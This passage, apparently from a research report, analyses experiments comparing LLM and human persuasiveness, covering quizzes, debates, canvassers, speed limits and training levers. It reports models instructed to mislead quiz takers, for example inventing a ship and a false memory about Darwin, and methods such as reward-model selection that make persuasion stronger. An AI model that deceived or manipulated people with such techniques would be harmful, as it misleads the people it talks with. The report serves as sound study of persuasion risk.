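Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders more reason to try in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (Other papers often cite an earlier version, whose first author was Philipp Schoenegger.) The 50 most persuasive of the 354 persuaders each received a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Quiz takers could earn the same bonus for accuracy, so following bad advice could cost them money.

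Each quiz taker answered ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were true-or-false trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Before each question, the persuader privately received an instruction to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one. The persuader and the quiz taker then chatted for two to three minutes. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. 354 people talked with a human, 354 talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group of 180 took the quiz alone.

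The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which people chose the answer their persuader argued for. The researchers also compared the share of correct answers with the control group's 70.2%.

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders | Claude divided by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 1.13 |
| Compliance, truthful persuasion | 88.6% | 85.1% | 1.04 |
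| Compliance, deceptive persuasion | 45.7% | 35.4% | 1.29 |
| Change in correct answers, truthful | +12.2 pp | +7.8 pp | 1.6 |
| Change in correct answers, deceptive | −15.1 pp | −7.8 pp | 1.9 |

All three differences in compliance are statistically significant, though the one for truthful persuasion (3.5 pp) is no longer significant when the easiest questions are excluded. The compliance ratios make Claude look only slightly better than the humans because they compare levels rather than effects. The last two rows give the effect ratios. Claude's effect was nearly twice the humans' when the aim was to mislead. On the trivia and invented-answer questions alone, Claude lowered accuracy by roughly 19 pp and the humans by about 9 pp, a ratio of about 2.1.

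By this measure, a model from 2024 was already about twice as persuasive as ordinary people with a financial incentive. But the multiple is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives 95% intervals of about 1.3 to 4 for deceptive persuasion and 1.1 to 2.6 for truthful persuasion. The comparison also covers only short chats about facts, where most people had little reason to defend their first answer.

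Claude changed more answers when deceiving people than when helping them, because there were more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct. The persuasion rate adjusts for this difference, and by that measure both Claude and humans were more persuasive when truthful than when deceptive. About 30% of the control group's answers were wrong. When truthful, Claude corrected the equivalent of 41% of these and humans 26%. When deceptive, Claude overturned the equivalent of 22% of the right answers and humans 11%.

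In a follow-up, 374 people talked with DeepSeek v3. Liu and colleagues recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the question types common to both. Overall compliance was 62.6% for DeepSeek and 59.3% for humans. The rates were 91.9% and 89.8% for truthful persuasion, and 34.7% and 28.2% for deceptive persuasion. Only the difference for deceptive persuasion was statistically significant. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the two groups came from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

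### An advantage that shrank

Claude's lead was largest on the first question, when compliance was about 13 points higher with Claude than with humans. The lead then shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question, so it had disappeared by the end. The human persuaders' results hardly changed.

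Most of the decline came from deceptive persuasion, where compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question. For truthful persuasion, it fell by 0.45 points, which was not statistically significant. People also became more sceptical after seeing through a lie. After a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

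Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute the decline to how the models communicated, rather than to quiz takers distrusting Claude because they recognised it as an AI. Although 91% of quiz takers did recognise Claude as an AI, about half the people who talked with a human also thought their partner was an AI, and they complied about as often as those who correctly guessed that their partner was human. Liu and colleagues note that this comparison was too small to be conclusive.

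The models wrote differently from the humans. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally". A statistical analysis linked these emphatic words to about 1.5 points of Claude's lead in compliance, although the cause may be some other feature of its writing that accompanies them. Confidence helps a persuader only if the other person doesn't know the right answer. When Claude argued that Charles Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle*, it named a different ship and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader arguing for the same wrong answer claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain.

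Because the model's lead faded, any claimed multiple depends on how long the experiment runs. An experiment that stops after one question would make the model look much better than one that continues for ten. It is less clear whether the lead would fade in political conversations. The quiz exposed people to falsehoods on about half the questions, and they could recognise many of these falsehoods. A model that argued honestly, or made claims people could not easily check, might keep more of its lead.

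### Combining the studies

These experiments give conflicting results on whether models outperform people at all. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz. It included only studies that compared a model directly with people, used different participants for each, and published enough statistics to calculate a standardised difference. These criteria excluded most of the 112 papers screened, and neither Anthropic's study nor the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was among the seven.

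The seven studies provided 12 estimates of the difference between models and humans, which the researchers expressed as Hedges' g (Cohen's d with a correction for small samples). The average was 0.02 in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 25, the models lead by half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

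An average close to zero might mean that models and people are about equally persuasive everywhere, or that models do better in some settings and worse in others. The I² statistic helps distinguish these possibilities by estimating how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Here it was 76%. If the 12 estimates had roughly equal weight, the published figures imply that the true differences had a standard deviation of about 0.1. In another study of this kind, either side could then easily have a true lead of 5 points on the same 100-point scale.

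Hölbling and colleagues looked for conditions that might explain this variation. The type of model, the subject, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message each explained little on their own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. GPT-4 did better than the Claude models, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which would be surprising if it reflected the models' real abilities.

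The researchers warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates six numbers from only 12 results. It is also very hard to tell whether the format, the subject or the model made the difference. Every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 study used single messages, and every Claude study used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health.

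The combined analysis also fails to reproduce one of the clearest results. Adding up its coefficients for a conversation with Claude about quiz questions gives 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236, or about −0.07, a slight advantage for humans. Liu and colleagues found Claude ahead by 7.6 points, or about 0.38 standard deviations. The analysis gives some support to the idea that conditions matter, but it does not reliably show how much each one matters.

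The pooled average is weak evidence about the strongest current model. The search ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in the included studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average excludes the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included randomly chosen online workers among their human persuaders, because they came more than a year too late. Adding more old studies would make the average more precise but no more relevant to newer models. Even if all the models were current, the average could be close to zero while the best model was far more persuasive than humans. Hedges' g also measures only the difference between a model and a human, so it could not show whether any model was twice as persuasive.

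## Experiments against the best human persuaders available

A model that is more persuasive than online workers may still be less persuasive than professionals or competitive debaters. Researchers can identify the best human persuaders in several ways, each with a weakness. A debating title shows that someone can win over trained judges, who are supposed to set their own opinions aside. A career in canvassing or sales shows that employers thought someone was worth paying, usually to talk face to face. A tournament on the experimental task itself tests the right skill, but the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Researchers can also estimate how much persuaders vary and calculate how good someone at the very top would be, but the result depends heavily on the estimated spread.

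### Debates before audiences and judges

In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, a system built for competitive debating, argued before a live audience that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a former European champion and world finalist. Support for the motion fell from 79% before the debate to 62% after it, and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. Natarajan won because his side gained support, but he also had much more room to gain, since most of the audience already supported the motion. The audience also thought, by 58% to 20%, that Project Debater had done more to enrich their knowledge.

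Hackenburg and colleagues cite Project Debater, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021, as an early system that could not match professional debaters. Unlike a judge's score, the audience vote records changes of view, but it can't measure how persuasive each side was because both spoke to the same people. The 17-point swing could mean that Natarajan was persuasive, that the machine put people off, or both.

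Judges' ratings measure persuasion less directly, because a speech can do well on all the criteria without changing anyone's mind. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) note in *Debatable Intelligence* that evaluating a debate speech involves the strength and relevance of its arguments, its coherence and organisation, and whether its style and tone are appropriate.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters. They held 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Five raters judged each anonymised debate, choosing a winner and scoring the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. Llama won 51.2% of the 500 verdicts and had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters. Even if the verdicts were independent,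 the 95% interval for its win rate would run from about 47% to 56%, so the model and the humans were roughly level.

Llama generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including convincingness and evidence. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether human or model. Even so, a win rate of 51.2% doesn't mean that the model and the humans changed opinions by the same amount.

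An earlier experiment did compare effects on opinion. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested written messages about divisive American political issues with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. Instructing GPT-4 to imitate the language and beliefs of a political party made no significant difference overall. The experiment did not include conversations, so the experts had no chance to answer a reader's objections.

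### The design of the 2026 experiments

None of these tests combined expert humans, live conversation and a group that nobody tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues combined all three in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Study 1 compared models with random laypeople, laypeople who had done well in a tournament, and elite debaters. In Study 2, the debaters returned after coaching. In Study 3, the models faced professional canvassers. A fourth study measured charitable donations instead of attitudes.

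The researchers recruited persuadees through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. A persuadee could talk with a human persuader only if one was free, so the researchers ran the experiments in four-hour windows with human persuaders and models online at the same time. The software enforced strict turn-taking. A persuadee could leave after the second turn, and the conversation closed if either side was inactive for four minutes. The researchers used GPT-4 to check whether people were engaging with the task, and excluded those who failed the check.

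People could return to discuss other statements. In the three studies of attitudes, 4,055 persuadees held 16,088 conversations, about four each. The analysis adjusts for the persuadee's first rating, the statement, and how many conversations the persuadee had already had. It also allows for differences between individual persuaders and between individual persuadees, because 20 conversations with one debater provide less information about debaters in general than one conversation with each of 20 debaters.

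The persuading models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, which earlier research had found was the most effective way to change attitudes. The models therefore benefited from previous experiments, while the humans in Study 1 received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

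The human groups differed in pay and preparation as well as skill:

| Human comparator | Persuaders | Conversations | Hourly pay | Notice | Paid preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | £12 | None | None | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | £24 | 4 days | None | 3 hours |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | £140 | 7 days | None | None |
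| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 1,081 | £30 | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | 7 hours |

The coached debaters' notice, preparation and practice include what they had for Study 1. In every group except the random laypeople, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The top tenth of the random laypeople each received £10. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models.

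All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had competed for an average of 8.9 years and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The canvassers were probably much more used to asking for donations than to arguing about government policy.

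The selected laypeople came from a separate tournament, which used the same task as Study 1 but a different pool of persuadees. Over three weeks and four elimination rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with 2,634 persuadees. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth of these workers to Study 1, who had learned only that they had advanced, not which of their conversations had worked.

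In Study 1, the selected laypeople moved opinion by 2.5 pp more than the random ones. Selection alone may not explain this gap. If individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, the average within the human groups, choosing exactly the top tenth would raise the average effect by only about 1.2 pp. Practice, higher pay and larger prizes may explain the rest, or the standard deviation among laypeople may be larger than 0.7 pp.

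### The effect ratio for each group

The models were significantly more persuasive than every human group. Random laypeople had an effect of 4.7 and the models' effect was 8.2 larger, so the effect ratio is (4.7 + 8.2)/4.7, or about 2.7.

| Human comparator | Human effect (pp) | Models' lead (pp) | Effect ratio | Rough 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 to 3.8 |
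| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The ratios and their ranges are calculated from the published figures. The ranges also depend on an assumption about how the errors in the human effect and the lead are related. The row for coached debaters compares them only with the models in Study 2, while the other rows use the models' average effect across all three studies.

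A model is at least twice as persuasive as a human when its lead over the human is at least as large as the human's own effect. Only the estimate for random laypeople meets this condition. The models' effect is about 13 pp in each of the first four rows, so the ratio falls because the humans they are compared with are more persuasive. Elite debaters were about 1.8 times as persuasive as random laypeople.

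Jack Clark announced the findings in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, under the headline "AI can decisively out-persuade humans". The headline describes the AI's lead fairly, since even the smallest lead in the table has an interval from 2.5 to 5.7 pp. The evidence about a doubling is much less decisive. The data for the canvassers and the selected laypeople are consistent with a true ratio of two, although both estimated ratios are slightly lower.

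The answer may also depend on whether "an AI model" means an average model or the best one. The table averages over several models, but Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer. Doubling the canvassers' effect would require 13.8 pp, only 1 pp above the models' average, so a single model could plausibly have done it. Doubling the elite debaters' effect would require 16.6 pp, which is 3.7 pp above the average, so a model would have needed a much larger advantage over the others.

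### Two figures for the lead over elite debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the models' lead over elite debaters at 4.6 pp in one analysis and 6.0 pp in another. The 4.6 pp figure comes from combining the three studies of attitudes and estimating one average effect for the models. The 6.0 pp figure comes from an analysis of Studies 1 and 2 that estimates the models' effect separately in each study and compares the debaters only with the models used in Study 1.

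With a lead of 6.0 pp and the same debaters' effect of 8.3 pp, the effect ratio is 14.3/8.3, or about 1.7, and its rough 95% range is 1.5 to 2.1. A ratio of two therefore falls just inside or just outside the range, depending on the analysis.

The higher figure is probably the better estimate for this purpose, because software randomly assigned the persuadees in Study 1 to either the debaters or those models. The combined analysis also includes conversations from Study 3, which took place about five months later and did not involve the debaters. The extra data make the estimate of the models' average effect more precise. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the studies, so much of the gap between 4.6 and 6.0 may be due to chance.

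The bonuses provide a rough check. Elite debaters earned an average of about £8.50 per conversation, or 57% of £15, which suggests the models were about 1.8 times as persuasive as they were. The same calculation gives 1.9 for the selected laypeople, who averaged about £8, and 1.5 for the coached debaters, who averaged about £10. These figures are approximate, especially if the researchers capped the bonus or never let it fall below zero, but they are close to the other estimates, and all are below two.

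### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have sometimes improved by studying machines that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this also works for persuasion. They invited the elite debaters back for Study 2, and 43 returned.

Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could reread their own conversations from Study 1 and see how much each had changed the persuadee's opinion. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written instead. They then argued for the same statements again, with the same incentives.

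The debaters began writing 19% longer messages and making 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (the interval ran from −0.5 to +2.5 points).

The models' lead shrank from 6.0 pp over the elite debaters to 4.1 pp over the coached ones. This 1.9 pp drop probably overstates what the debaters gained, because their own improvement was only 1.0 pp. About half of the drop seems to have come from a lower estimate of the models' effect in Study 2.

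The experiment also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so any real improvement could have come from further preparation and experience with the task rather than from the tool. Even a gain of 2.5 pp, the top of the interval, would be less than half of the models' original 6.0 pp lead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that eight hours of coaching does not remove that lead, but much weaker evidence about what months of practice could achieve.

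### Whether any individual beats the models

Because a group's average can hide exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, since the coached debaters were estimated separately before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with an average of 13.9 pp for the models in those studies.

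The best persuader's figure of 9.9 pp is the result after Hackenburg and colleagues applied shrinkage, which moves each person's result towards the average of their group. The result moves further when the person has had fewer conversations and when people in the group seem to differ less. Without this correction, choosing the highest result among several hundred people would mostly select for luck.

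A rough calculation shows how strong the correction can be. The elite debaters had about 18 conversations each. If persuadees' final ratings have an unexplained spread of 15 points, as in the invented example at the start of this report, the average over 18 conversations has a standard error of 15/√18, or 3.5 pp. If the debaters' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, the share of the variation between their raw averages that reflects real differences is

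0.7² / (0.7² + 3.5²) = 0.04

A debater whose raw average is 10 points above the group average would therefore get an estimate only 0.4 points above the group average. This explains why the best individual's estimate of 9.9 pp is so close to the coached debaters' average of 9.7 pp. The data contain no strong evidence that any debater was far more persuasive than the rest, but such a debater would be hard to detect with so few conversations per person.

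Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the models' effect in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Chance would produce about 16 such results if every human were exactly as persuasive as the models, and fewer if they were all several points less persuasive. The three results are therefore consistent with nobody being more persuasive than the models, but they don't rule out a few exceptional people.

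To estimate how people they had not tested would perform, the researchers assumed that individual effects follow a bell curve. They estimated that a new persuader's probability of outperforming the models was below 0.1% for every group, with the highest probability, 0.09%, for selected laypeople. Given that group's average effect of 7.2 pp, this probability implies a standard deviation of about 2 pp among its members, roughly three times the average spread within groups.

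Taken literally, 0.09% means that about one in 1,100 people as good as the top tenth of the tournament, or about one in 11,000 British adults, could out-persuade the models after similar practice. That would be several thousand people in Britain. But the true number could easily be zero, because a bell curve is least reliable this far from its centre.

The estimate for elite debaters is even less certain. The researchers found no measurable variation among them, so they substituted the average spread of 0.7 pp. On that assumption, a debater better than all but one in a million would move opinion by about 11.6 pp, still less than the models. If the spread were 2 pp, as it was among the selected laypeople, more than one in 500 debaters would exceed 13.9 pp. The models beat every group of experts on average, but the experiments don't establish that they beat the best human alive.

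### Topics and audiences

The models' lead over the humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten policy statements. If the humans were about equally persuasive on every statement, the models would have doubled the humans' effect on the statement with the largest lead but not on the one with the smallest.

The researchers also divided persuadees in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 subgroups. The lead was significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 pp. After allowing for the number of tests, only the persuadee's initial attitude and knowledge of the issue significantly changed the size of the lead.

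The models also converted more of the people who initially opposed a statement (48%, against 24–34% for the human groups). The average difference was 16.5 pp (interval 12.9 to 20.1 pp). This lead is much larger than the one on the rating scale because it counts people who switched from opposition to support, rather than the average distance moved. The conversion rate may be the more relevant measure in a referendum, if stated support leads to votes.

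### Were the humans at their best?

Human persuaders' neglect of facts may explain part of the models' lead, but the results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. The models concentrated on information, while in 71% of human conversations the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied mainly on facts, and the models led the humans who relied mainly on facts by 6.0 pp. Because the persuaders chose their own approach, this comparison doesn't prove that changing it would have made no difference.

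Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result either. Many human persuaders held several conversations in a row, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in the persuaders' effectiveness. They also found that longer waits for a human partner did not change the models' lead.

A more serious limitation is that everyone communicated by text. Canvassers and debaters have mostly practised speaking, and text removes their tone of voice, facial expressions and much of their ability to build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans may do better, or worse, in speech. They cite research that found only a small persuasive benefit from presenting political messages as video rather than text, and no benefit from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. The video messages were not live conversations, and neither finding shows how a champion debater would do against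 a model in person.

The persuaders and persuadees were also strangers. A friend or doctor may be persuasive because the other person already trusts them, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the models might not outperform persuaders like these. They also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The canvassers had less effect than the debaters, which is some evidence that professional experience is not enough, but they also had less preparation, and policy was not their usual subject.

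The persuadees were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation and could return for more. The models also led in persuadees' first sessions, so their lead did not depend on people who had become used to the task. This makes the result more credible for volunteers, but people who would refuse or ignore such a conversation may still respond differently.

Finally, the chat software may have put the humans at a disadvantage. Besides disabling copying and pasting, it prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they had to write every message during their own turn. This slowed them down, which may matter because the coached debaters matched a model restricted to human speed and message length.

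## Speed, message length and number of exchanges

In Study 2, the coached debaters took an average of 110 seconds to send a reply, and their replies averaged 59 words. The unrestricted models took less than a second and wrote 294 words. The models therefore produced far more text in a given time, a measure called throughput. To measure how much of the models' lead came from this, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some of the persuadees to models that worked at roughly human speed.

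### Slowing the model down

The limits came from the elite debaters' behaviour in Study 1. Software held back each of the model's replies for a random time that averaged 92 seconds, and the researchers aimed for an average message of 51 words. The delay was easy to control, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, with some regularly writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

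next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5 = 42 words. Averaging 42 words over the second half would bring its overall average down to 51. In practice, the restricted models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

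When the models' speed and message length were restricted, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The coached debaters' effect was 9.7 pp, so the restricted models were between about 0.8 and 1.2 times as persuasive as the debaters, which rules out a doubling at this speed and message length.

Because the assignment was random, the restriction must have caused the loss of about 4 percentage points. But it changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Testing short, instant messages and long, delayed ones would separate their effects.

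The restriction also matched individual messages but not total conversation length. Conversations with the restricted models lasted about 6.5 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the models still wrote more in total (about 360 words versus 280). If both had written the same number of words overall, the debaters might have been slightly more persuasive.

Even at human speed, the models' effect was about twice the 4.7 pp that random laypeople achieved in Study 1, though this comparison is rough because it crosses two studies and the laypeople worked at their own pace. The result is consistent with the earlier ten-minute debates, in which GPT-4 with personal information out-persuaded online workers while writing less than they did. Throughput may therefore explain the models' lead over trained debaters but not all of their lead over ordinary people.

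### Effect per word, per exchange and per minute

"Twice as persuasive" can also mean twice as efficient, where efficiency is the persuasive effect divided by a resource such as words, exchanges or minutes. The figures below are rough because they come from dividing published averages rather than from analysing individual conversations.

| | Coached debaters | Restricted models | Unrestricted models |
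|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 59 | 55 | 294 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.7 | about 6.5 | about 6.5 |
| Total words | about 280 | about 360 | about 1,900 |
| Persuasive effect | 9.7 pp | about 9.7 pp | 13.8 pp |
| Effect per 100 words | 3.5 pp | 2.7 pp | 0.7 pp |
| Effect per turn | 2.1 pp | 1.5 pp | 2.1 pp |

The unrestricted models were about 1.4 times as persuasive as the coached debaters per conversation, equally persuasive per turn, and about a fifth as persuasive per word.

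Measuring efficiency per word favours brief persuaders if later words add less than earlier ones. The unrestricted models wrote more than five times as many words as the restricted ones but had only 1.4 times the effect, so most of the extra words added little. We therefore can't assume that a debater who wrote 1,900 words would have had the same effect per word. A fairer test of efficiency would compare both sides at the same total length.

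Effect per turn has a different problem, because persuadees could leave after the second turn and so partly chose how many turns to have. Some may have left because they were bored and others because they already agreed. Dividing the effect by the number of turns treats both kinds of conversation as equally quick.

Effect per minute depends on whose time is counted. The coached debaters spent nearly nine minutes per conversation preparing their replies, while the unrestricted models spent a few seconds. Per minute of the persuader's time, the models were more than 100 times as persuasive, mostly because they write faster.

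The persuadee's time is a more useful measure. A persuadee talking with an unrestricted model hardly waited but had 1,900 words to read, which would take about eight minutes at 240 words a minute, while one talking with a coached debater spent nearly nine minutes waiting and about one minute reading. If persuadees spent similar amounts of time typing in both cases, the model's advantage per minute was probably close to its advantage per conversation.

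### Time needed to reach a set change

Another approach is to fix the result and measure how long each persuader takes to achieve it. A model would be twice as persuasive in this sense if it raised people's agreement by 10 points in half as many exchanges as a human. This requires a stopping rule for ending a conversation when the person hasn't reached the target, and a way of counting people who never reach it.

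Suppose a human and a model each talk with 100 people for up to six exchanges. The table shows how many people have reached the target so far.

| After | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 exchanges | 10 | 10 |
| 4 exchanges | 20 | 30 |
| 6 exchanges | 20 | 60 |

After any number of exchanges, the model has persuaded at least as many people as the human. But among people who reached the target, the average is 3 exchanges for the human and 4.7 for the model, so the human looks faster. This happens because the human's average leaves out the 80 people the human failed to persuade, while the model's average includes the harder cases that only the model persuaded.

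Counting everyone who failed to reach the target as having taken six exchanges gives averages of 5.4 for the human and 5.2 for the model, which look almost equal. If the limit were ten exchanges and nobody else changed their mind, the averages would be 8.6 and 6.8. The multiple therefore depends on the stopping rule, even when the same people change their minds at the same points. Reporting the share of people who have reached the target after each exchange is more informative.

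The control group must give ratings just as often, because each extra rating is another chance to reach the target through drift alone. Researchers also need to decide whether someone who reaches the target and then falls back counts as a success.

Most persuasion experiments can't measure how quickly beliefs change because they ask for opinions only before and after the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 255 participants each discussed one proposition with GPT-5 for four turns and also reported their belief during the conversation. The paths their beliefs took differed in ways that a before-and-after comparison would not show. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a model reaches a given change faster than a person.

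The timing of persuasion also varies between kinds of conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to identify the turn at which persuasion happened in two collections of dialogues. In one collection it usually happened in the last turn or two, and in the other it was spread across the middle and later turns. Stopping after a few exchanges would miss many successes in the first collection. But if conversations tend to end once someone agrees, success will appear near the end regardless of their length.

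People may change their minds less often as a conversation goes on. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the share of people who changed their position at each turn generally fell towards zero, and from turn 21 most people kept the same position. A model may therefore have a low average effect per turn over 30 turns simply because the conversation continued after most of the persuasion had happened.

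The models' advantage may also change as an exchange gets longer. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a judge model scored simulated debates after each of six turns. Stronger models' scores kept rising, while weaker models' scores levelled off sooner. If people reacted like the judge, long conversations would favour strong models. However, Claude's lead over humans shrank over repeated quiz questions. The quiz result is better evidence about people, but it comes from a series of separate questions rather than one long argument.

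### Conversations compared with single messages

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether exchanging messages with a model persuades people more than reading a written message. It also varied how the models argued and how they were trained. Across three experiments, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues and measured each effect against a control group. The experiments had no human persuaders, so the results can be used to compare models and methods with each other but not with people.

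Persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a single message of about 200 words. For both models, a conversation had roughly one and a half times the effect of a message. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. The paper describes the conversations as 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

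The message was much more efficient per minute, since most people can read 200 words in under a minute. GPT-4.5's message had an effect of about 3.5 pp per 100 words, similar to the coached debaters' figure in the 2026 experiments. The topics and participants differed, but this suggests models can be efficient per word when they write briefly.

The advantage of GPT-4o's conversation over its message also shrank. After a month, the conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 pp and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0 pp, so the conversation went from being about 1.45 times as persuasive as the message to only 1.06 times. The later ratio is imprecise, because the message's remaining effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 4.5 pp, but the decrease in the gap was statistically significant. In a second set of GPT-4o conversations, 42% of the effect remained after a month, compared with 36%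 in the first.

### Changing the instructions and the training

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, 27% more than the 8.3 pp from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 pp.

Having more exchanges did not make a model more persuasive. Some models were told to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Among models without personal information about the participant in the third experiment, those told to use deep canvassing sent about 8 messages per conversation, compared with 6.7 for those told to provide information. Across the experiments, deep canvassing was less persuasive than even the simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this shows only how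 well models used the technique, and that humans may use it better.

Training made a larger difference, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most effective method used a reward model, a second model trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This added 2.3 percentage points (pp) to an average effect of 7.3 pp for open-source models. It made an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it added only 0.6 pp. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect.

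By comparison, using ten times as much computing power to train a model was associated with a 1.6 pp increase, and giving the model personal information added about 0.4 pp. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 pp, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A claim that AI is twice as persuasive as a human may therefore be true of one version of a model and false of another.

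No single change doubled the models' effect, and neither did combining them. The researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp, 1.7 times the average of 9.4 pp across all conversations.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think models persuade mainly by providing more information. They measure the amount of information by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12.

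Persuadees' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the models lowered ratings of how strong their arguments were and how much persuadees had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but lowered ratings of how well persuadees felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation by only 6 or 7 points. Persuadees also rated the restricted models as 7.5 points more human, which could explain the loss of persuasiveness only if people find humans less convincing.

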